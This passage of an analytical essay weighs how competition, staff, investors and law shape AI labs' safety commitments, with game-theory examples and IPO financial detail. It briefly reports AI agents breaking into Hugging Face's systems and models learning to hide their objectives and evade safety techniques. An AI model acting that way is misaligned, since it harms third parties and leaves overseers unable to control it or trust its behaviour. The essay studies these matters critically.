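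The star Turner had in mind was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to act, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. At Turner's request, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court over similar terms.

Turner knew that a promise from Pichai might be vague, so he used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract terms and rules for enforcing them. The chief scientist would appoint a review body, with two of its seven seats reserved for Google Cloud. It could delay a contract for up to ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to all AI staff. In effect, Turner wanted Dean to use his personal influence to create a structure that would remain after Dean left.

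Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. By Turner's account, nobody had told him what they thought of the proposal when news broke on 27 April that Google had signed.

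Other employees had also protested. More than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, told Bloomberg that the company had responded by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google abandoned the project. Fortune (2026) concluded that Google's staff had become less powerful since then.

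Few of those who protested in 2026 seem to have been ready to resign. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Mayrhofer called the decision "unavoidable" in a letter to colleagues quoted in TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. If hardly anyone will act on a threat to resign, managers can treat a long list of signatures as a complaint without much risk of losing staff.

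Staff pressure still had some effect. Turner cites a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the 2018 protests, and that employees' support for Anthropic's lawsuits added to their concerns. He also writes that Google's ethics review apparently stopped a bid for a drone contract.

Turner lost the argument he describes, and he could not see what senior people did in private. He infers from the weak terms of the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean may have threatened to leave and failed to change the terms, or judged that a threat would get Google worse terms. Turner has stronger evidence about his own proposal. The head of DeepMind had asked for an evaluation of it, and Turner never received one.

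Dean did leave in August, to start Discovery Loop. Turner added a note praising him for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. The Week's *Google* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that attributes the departure to venture funding and the chance to run his own company. The same article notes that Dean had publicly criticised the government's immigration policy, which few other technology executives had done. Whatever his reasons, Google lost someone with the standing to object and a record of doing so, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument.

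Under similar pressure, Anthropic refused and Google gave way, so Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm".

### Shares and shared beliefs

Turner thinks people inside a company have worse incentives than an outside board because they own its shares, like their colleagues and see themselves as part of the company. Suppose a Larkfield researcher has $4 million in shares but must stay two more years to keep half of them. Resigning over the shorter tests would cost the researcher $2 million. Staying and winning the argument could also cost money, because delaying the model may lower the value of the shares.

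Managers can weaken a threat to resign on principle by offering staff more money to stay. Turner planned to rely on Dean alone partly because a larger group is easy to split. If several senior people threatened to leave together, he argues, Google could offer some of them a retention bonus of $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could change anything.

A lab can also use shares to discourage staff from saying publicly why they left. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign although he believed refusing would cost his family most of its wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the policy and released former employees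 from the promise.

An employee who can already sell enough shares to retire is freer to resign than one with a mortgage and no savings. Anthropic's stock market listing may therefore have made its longest-serving staff more independent, while newer colleagues still have to stay to earn their shares. But staff with money at stake do not necessarily push a lab towards caution. In November 2023, OpenAI staff revolted against the board that was supposed to guard the lab's mission.

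Anthropic's defenders can answer that it attracts people who would give up money for safety. This may be true, but anyone who joined has probably also accepted the company's founding argument that careful people should build powerful AI because others will build it anyway. Staff can use that argument to answer almost any doubt about a particular release, since holding back would give a less careful rival the lead. Researchers who reject the argument and think that nobody should build such systems yet mostly never applied. Anthropic's staff may therefore argue fiercely about how to test a model but seldom hear a colleague question whether the company should be making it.

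Hirschman expected people who had given up a lot to join an organisation to be slow to admit that it was getting worse, but to fight harder than others to fix it once they did. At a lab, the delay could matter more than the later effort to fix things. Someone who turned down Meta's money to work at Anthropic has a strong motive to believe that Anthropic is still keeping its promises, and may excuse several small breaches before objecting to a large one.

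Staff also have power only as long as a lab needs them. When Weng left Thinking Machines, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve their successors, according to Axios. The more of that work AI systems do, the fewer researchers a lab has to keep happy. If software could train Larkfield's next model, the managers could shorten the tests and let go of all three researchers they now depend on.

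## The view that competition wears down every lab

Trustees, a rich parent company and loyal staff can restrain a lab but not its competitors. Suppose Larkfield's managers keep the eight-week testing rule. The impatient customer signs with a rival that tests for two weeks. Some of Larkfield's researchers move there because they want to work on the best models, and officials drafting AI rules start asking the rival for advice. A year later, Larkfield has less money and influence, and people are using the rival's hastily tested model anyway. On this view, every lab will eventually find a respectable reason to relax its rules, whatever its legal structure, and only a rule that binds all labs can last.

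### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. Most shareholders would rather keep the company clean, but a shareholder with a tiny fraction of the votes knows that refusing won't stop the takeover, and so takes the money. Directors who expect such a bid make the company dirtier themselves, so that a bidder has nothing to gain.

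Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, soon after OpenAI's directors dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, develops it further, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave shares to the two groups whose loss would hurt them most, their skilled staff and the companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does and can cripple a lab by leaving.

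Superstakeholders have this power largely because labs compete. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

The chapter considers whether a lab could pay people in ways that reward caution. Staff might receive extra shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals. But someone would have to judge whether it had met them, and a researcher who collects the shares in three years loses nothing if a disaster comes in ten. A lab could also sell bonds that it must repay only if it departs from its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash, but it would be hard to find enough buyers. Under either scheme, people who doubt that AI is dangerous could still work for, or invest in, a less careful lab.

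The chapter concludes that citizens who take the threat seriously should not rely on private arrangements to address it. Tallarita had reached a similar view. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, quotes Tallarita's warning that even creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

### A race between two labs

Two labs can both relax their rules even though both would prefer restraint. In a made-up example, Larkfield and a rival, Brenwick, must each decide whether to test a new model for eight weeks or two. The scores below show how good each outcome is for each lab's managers, counting both their business and their wish to avoid a disaster. Larkfield's score comes first.

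| | Brenwick tests for eight weeks | Brenwick tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield tests for eight weeks** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Larkfield tests for two weeks** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Brenwick tests for eight weeks, Larkfield scores 8 by cutting its own tests and 6 by keeping them. If Brenwick cuts its tests, Larkfield scores 3 by cutting too and 1 by keeping its own. Larkfield therefore scores 2 points more by cutting, whatever Brenwick does. Brenwick's managers face the same choice, so both labs cut their tests and score 3, although both would have scored 6 if they had kept them.

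A promise between the labs wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking it. Now suppose a regulator takes 4 points from any lab that cuts its tests. If Brenwick doesn't cut its tests, Larkfield would score 4 by cutting and 6 by keeping the rule. If Brenwick does cut, Larkfield would score −1 by cutting and 1 by keeping the rule. Both labs now test for eight weeks and score 6, with no penalty. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 4.

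The managers may care more about safety than these numbers reflect. Suppose beating a careful rival with a badly tested model is worth only 5 to them, not 8. Larkfield would then prefer to keep the rule if Brenwick keeps it, and to cut if Brenwick cuts. Let *p* be the chance that Brenwick keeps the rule. Larkfield can expect 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from keeping it and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from cutting, so it should keep the rule when *p* is above two-thirds.

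That gets harder as more labs join the race. Suppose one careless rival is enough to take Larkfield's customer, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping the rule. With three rivals, there is about a 73% chance that all of them keep it, so Larkfield keeps it too. With four, the chance falls to about 66%, just below the two-thirds Larkfield needs, so it cuts its tests even though it considers each rival very likely to keep the rule.

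Whether labs need a regulator with penalties depends partly on whether their managers would cut safety work even when a rival is careful, or only out of fear that the rival will cut its own. Managers who act only out of fear need a reliable way to see what other labs are doing, rather than a penalty. Labs also compete over many releases, so one might maintain its safety work now to keep a rival's cooperation later. But that works only while nobody expects a single release to decide the race, and AI that helps build its successors could give one lab a permanent lead.

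### How the companies rewrote their rules

All four companies' frontier safety frameworks include some allowance for what other developers do.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model, or take other precautions, if it nears a danger threshold before protections are ready | February 2025: adoption of the recommended measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
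| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: release more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards, and possibly reduce those safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures |
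| Meta | None | February 2025: stop developing a model that would uniquely make a catastrophe possible, if Meta can't reduce the risk |

Google DeepMind explained that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer of such models adopts them. A thief who can't steal Google's model weights may steal a similar model from a company with weaker security. The argument is sound but limited. Fear of going out of business can't explain the change, because Google DeepMind made it before OpenAI or Anthropic made theirs and had the richest parent of the three.

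OpenAI kept its original limit on releasing risky models for a little over a year. It set the limit in the first version of its framework and repeated it in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, it dropped the limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

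That summary makes the first part of the change sound larger than it was. The old score measured the danger that remained after safeguards, while the new levels measure what a model could do without them. A model with "high" abilities and excellent safeguards might have passed under both systems. But with the old score gone, outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's recent models would have met the original limit.

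The clause on rivals more clearly loosened OpenAI's policy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a model would raise the danger to everyone and reduce what its own safeguards could achieve. To make the change, OpenAI must judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition sets a minimum, but one that depends on how careless the rival is. If Brenwick tests for two weeks, OpenAI could meet the condition by testing for three.

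Anthropic had made the strongest promise. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the commitment when it took effect that February. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", the kind of trap shown in the table of payoffs. It argued that if a careful developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now lists its own plans separately from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, and wrote of those industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

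Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This resembles the strategy of the more safety-minded Larkfield, which keeps its rule when it trusts its rivals to do the same. But Anthropic makes no promise for the case that matters most in a race, when its safeguards aren't ready and a careless rival is close behind.

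Meta built a comparison with existing models into its first framework, so it had no earlier text to relax. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gave a would-be poisoner no more help than one already on the market wouldn't qualify. Meta reasonably wanted to focus on the danger its own model would add, but this means a rival's release can weaken Meta's rule even if Meta doesn't change the text.

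Such clauses spread in both independent labs and in-house divisions, as expected if competition wears down every lab. But their spread doesn't prove that competitive pressure caused it. A safety researcher with no interest in profit might write the same exception, because a pause that hands the lead to a reckless company could do more harm than good.

### Critics and defenders of Anthropic's revision

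Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and published its reasons, before it faced the situation it feared, which it said "has not yet arisen". That timing counts in its favour, but it also means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused if the race had forced it to choose.

Anthropic made some of its smaller changes at more convenient moments. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and in the same revision it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users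 was the greater danger. That may be right, but outsiders had little time to dispute it before the launch.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments in February 2026, and that some of them no longer trust such commitments from any lab.

Other critics think the drift began much earlier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talks with Dario Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its competitors' models. Some employees have replied that staying behind the frontier was once a priority but never a commitment. The critics answer that a company raising money for dangerous technology should not give its backers a false impression, even by accident. They want Anthropic's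 staff to demand stronger oversight, because leaders who can rewrite a policy can stop following it whenever they choose.

Defenders point out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its rules if reckless rivals were about to overtake it. It also announced the 2026 change openly, and leaving in place a promise it didn't expect to keep would have misled people more over time. These are good replies to the charge of dishonesty, but they don't answer the complaint about oversight.

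Anthropic has accepted some additional oversight. Since April 2026, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and they must approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. But if their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must both approve it. The company's charter does not give the trustees this power over releases. The weakness is that the board must consult the trustees before changing the policy but does not need their approval.

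The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its other promises don't cover. This is much easier to keep than a promise to pause.

### OpenAI slows down

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the kind of choice these frameworks are meant to settle. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and about early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework.

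*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its most advanced training. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article from The Rupture Brief.

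If the first table described the race perfectly, OpenAI would not have paused while its rivals carried on. The pause is better evidence of restraint than any clause in a framework. Still, it would be more convincing had there been no scandal behind it. The company's agents had just broken into another firm's computers, and a second incident might have hurt it more than a delay. The claim about competitive harm also comes from OpenAI's own leaders, in an essay asking their rivals to accept limits.

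In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level, but it announced the rewrite only when Astra was already close to that level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

### Whether a careful leader raises standards

Anthropic's founders argue instead that a careful lab with leading models can set an example that customers, researchers and governments then expect other labs to follow. Larkfield can't stop Brenwick from cutting its tests to two weeks, but it can make the cut harder to defend by showing that eight weeks of testing is practical.

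The order of events gives this some support, since Anthropic published its framework first and the other three companies followed within 18 months. GovAI notes that company frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, the voluntary promises may have been most useful as a model for legislators, even though the companies later relaxed them.

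But governments were also pressing companies to publish such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to do so. Meta may have been keeping that promise rather than following Anthropic. Companies can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all added conditions about rivals within about 12 months.

Stronger evidence would be a burdensome practice that spread from one lab to its closest competitors before any law or major customer required it. Suppose Larkfield began publishing its outside testers' full reports, and Brenwick did the same four months later, even though its first report was embarrassing. If companies that don't compete with Larkfield kept their reports private, Larkfield's example would probably explain Brenwick's decision. The evidence would be stronger still if Brenwick continued after Larkfield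 stopped. A fair assessment should also include the harm a leader can do, since Larkfield's impressive models might have led Brenwick to hurry in the first place.

Competition could also modestly strengthen safeguards under Anthropic's 2026 policy. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to do so, but it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Cheap improvements should therefore spread more easily than expensive ones.

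### The proposals for joint limits

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI proposed that the labs slow down together. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's plan to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it hasn't seen. A lower score means better predictions, and models with lower scores have generally been more capable.

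OpenAI tests its models on private computer code and reports their loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would agree not to go below a first loss limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

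A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

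Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and explaining why they couldn't settle the matter. Each lab measures its loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same at another. Loss also doesn't reflect what models learn in later training, when a lab rewards them for good answers. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Kaplan warned that a limit on the first stage of training would push labs to do more later training, which "may be a more dangerous path".

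The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs, whereas neither OpenAI essay named an outside verifier. In the two-lab example, if Brenwick judges its tests by its own standard, Larkfield learns almost nothing from hearing that Brenwick has kept the rule. Evaluators would give the more trusting Larkfield the assurance it needs, but they wouldn't restrain managers who gain by cutting even when everyone else is careful, unless somebody could punish a lab that failed. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic alone would also leave Google, Meta and Chinese developers free to continue.

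American competition law may also hinder competitors who agree to slow down, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

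The suit came before the November proposals. The subscribers may find their case hard to prove, because public statements that slowing down would be wise fall short of an agreement to do it. A signed limit on training would be much easier to identify as an agreement. Companies that merely obey a law wouldn't have this problem.

### Laws that already bind both kinds of company

Managers who feel that competition limits their choices should want rules that bind every lab. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, which became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic's record fits the competition view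 only partly, because it wanted a common rule but pressed for a less strict one.

The California act applies to large developers of advanced models, whether independent or part of a larger company. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

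The act also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, but it would have required Anthropic to explain why.

Both independent labs now keep the documents they write for regulators separate from their voluntary promises. Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves California's legal definitions to separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover legal requirements in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond them. The separation may be for administrative convenience, but it also lets either company relax a voluntary promise while still following everything in its legal document.

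The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the enforced rule in the two-lab example. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a code of practice that describes how to comply. Meta refused to sign but must still show compliance in some other way.

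The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $6 billion for Meta based on its 2025 figures. A fine that large could change a release decision, even one that Zuckerberg favoured. But the Commission would first have to discover that the company had cut its tests, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

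## Does outside capital press harder than a parent's profits?

An independent lab has to keep the support of many customers and investors, including shareholders, lenders and the firms that supply its chips, while an in-house AI division has to persuade only its parent. Customers and investors can punish a company for releasing a model too late, and they usually act faster than a regulator, which can fine it for releasing one too soon.

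### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic left full third-quarter results out of its October 2026 prospectus and added them a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion first reported and about 12 times the year-earlier figure. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

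Anthropic has plenty of money for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In November it received about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). It expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, which would bring the total to roughly $264 billion. Larkfield had enough cash for five months, whereas Anthropic could cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for nearly four years without any revenue.

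But those expenses will rise, because Anthropic has committed to buying more computing power. Mowshowitz put these commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the October filing, and the amended filing gave a total of $895.4 billion, spread over about two decades. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. That is more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would bring in over four quarters at its latest revenue rate.

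Anthropic's plans therefore depend on growth. Sales rose 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note, nearly half of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on unmet conditions or is in contracts with termination rights, which leaves more than $680 billion that Anthropic would find hard to get out of.

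Anthropic signed these contracts because it expected demand to grow and wanted cheaper computing power than it could rent at short notice, not because investors imposed them. But the contracts give its managers a reason to worry about any delay that slows sales, even without pressure from shareholders.

### What the parents can afford

| Company | Revenue per quarter | Operating result per quarter | Large payments ahead |
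|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027 |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $127.6 billion | Profit of $40.6 billion | Up to $205 billion of capital investment in 2026 |
| Meta, quarterly average for 2025 | $50 billion | Profit of $21 billion | $135–145 billion of investment in 2026 |

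Alphabet and Meta make far more money than Anthropic, but they also plan to invest more than they earn. At its latest quarterly rate, Alphabet would make an operating profit of about $162 billion a year, less than the $205 billion it may invest in 2026. Meta's planned investment is at least 1.6 times its 2025 operating profit. Operating profit is not the same as cash, but both companies have to think about lenders and shareholders too. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025.

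Alphabet's and Meta's AI divisions have no reserves of their own. If Sundar Pichai wanted to move half of DeepMind's chips to Google Cloud, DeepMind's managers could only try to talk him out of it. Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike a safety decision, but they can't demand their money back. A rich parent can therefore protect a division from outside investors while leaving it more exposed to a single executive than Anthropic is to any one shareholder.

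### Suppliers that own shares, lend money and compete

The seven companies in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Amazon did not take part, but it owns more of Anthropic than any of these suppliers. At the $83 offer price, Lichtenberg values Amazon's stake at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. If Amazon could convert all its loans to Anthropic into shares, it would own 23.6% of the company.

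These shares have no vote, so the suppliers' power comes mostly from their contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing power it uses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may serve themselves or other customers first when computing power is scarce. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as head of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that these stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

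Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from Broadcom and can pay with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, which means borrowing the rent from Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so repaying $1 billion of notes after three years would cost about $1.31 billion at 9% or $1.47 billion at 13%.

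Google's money could put more direct pressure on a safety decision, because Google can tie up to $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. A lab that withheld a model might lose sales and then miss the target for its next payment. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model before missing one. The listing has reduced this pressure. According to Zinner, Google's agreement had offered another $20 billion, and its purchase of about $10 billion of shares used up half of that. Anthropic now has that $10 billion with no further conditions.

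Google may not want to hurry Anthropic. If Anthropic withheld a model for six months, Google's shares in the company would probably lose value, but Google would still collect Anthropic's minimum payments for computing power and could sell Gemini to customers who didn't want to wait. An ordinary investor would take the same kind of loss without either source of revenue. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

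Evidence that investors have already weakened Anthropic's safety policy is also thin. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the company's value beside the history of its promise to pause training. Anthropic had the promise when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and had dropped it by the time it was worth $380 billion. Tech Trenches explicitly does not claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's value had risen so steadily that almost any change to the policy, good or bad, would have come at a higher valuation than the previous change.

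### A six-month delay

Suppose the nerve agent case arose at Anthropic, and the company withheld the model for six months while engineers fixed the problem, losing a fifth of its revenue during that time. At the latest rate, Anthropic would take in $33.9 billion over two quarters, so the delay would cost it about $6.8 billion. At the earlier figure of $16.8 billion a quarter, the cost would be $6.7 billion.

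| What the $6.8 billion is compared with | Amount | Loss as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cash and available credit, with the proceeds of the listing | About $264 billion | 2.6% |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 9.6% |
| All of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.8% |
| Alphabet's operating profit over six months, at its third-quarter rate | About $81 billion | 8.4% |

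Anthropic could pay for this delay from its reserves. If its costs stayed the same, its operating loss for the half-year would grow from about $1.1 billion to $7.9 billion, which would bring bad press but would not threaten the company. Alphabet could lose the same amount and still report an operating profit of about $74 billion. It would probably lose less, because most people would keep using Google Search while they waited for the next Gemini.

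Anthropic's managers would probably worry more about what this calculation leaves out, starting with growth. If revenue would otherwise have kept rising by 47% a quarter, and the delay stopped all growth and also cost the company a fifth of its existing sales, the shortfall over six months would be about $34 billion, five times the simple estimate. Few companies keep growing that fast, so this is close to a worst case, but computing contracts signed in expectation of growth make even a milder slowdown expensive.

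The share price could matter even more. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would wipe out $150 billion, about 22 times the lost revenue. The company would lose no cash, but each founder's shares would be worth about $2 billion less, other employees would lose money too, and Anthropic would have to give up more of the company the next time it sold shares. *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, an article from the news outlet SAN, predicts that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic "slow and too safe" even if it had made the right decision.

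A delay might also lead some researchers to leave for a lab whose newest model was already in use. Delaying one model would affect the value of employees' shares less at Alphabet than at Anthropic, since most of Alphabet's profit would continue. The head of Google Cloud might still complain to Pichai about lost sales, and Pichai could end the delay that day. Anthropic's investors would have to wait for managers or directors to give in.

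The calculation also includes only the cost of waiting. If Anthropic had sold the model and it had helped someone kill thousands of people, the company could have lost far more than $6.8 billion. A delay may therefore serve shareholders as well as the public, but managers can measure lost sales within weeks and may never know whether the delay prevented a disaster.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

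People who bought Anthropic shares in November had fair warning that the company might put safety ahead of their returns. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company noted its duties as a public benefit corporation and called that legal form consistent with a "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility."

The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 when Facebook went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a single AI catastrophe. It also told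 investors that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which could make it harder to measure whether a model is safe.

Anthropic warns investors that it "may imminently meet" the point at which its Responsible Scaling Policy treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. Investors can't know what those rules will cost, but the warning gives them less reason to complain later that they weren't told.

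Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the length of a passage is weak evidence of what managers will do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". If so, investors who expected a normal company may be angrier when a real delay comes. A blunter statement might have lowered the share price in November but attracted buyers less likely to object.

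Anthropic already faces a smaller choice between its rules and its revenue. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, so cutting off those customers would be only partial evidence that it puts its principles ahead of sales.

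### Start-ups that lost their leaders

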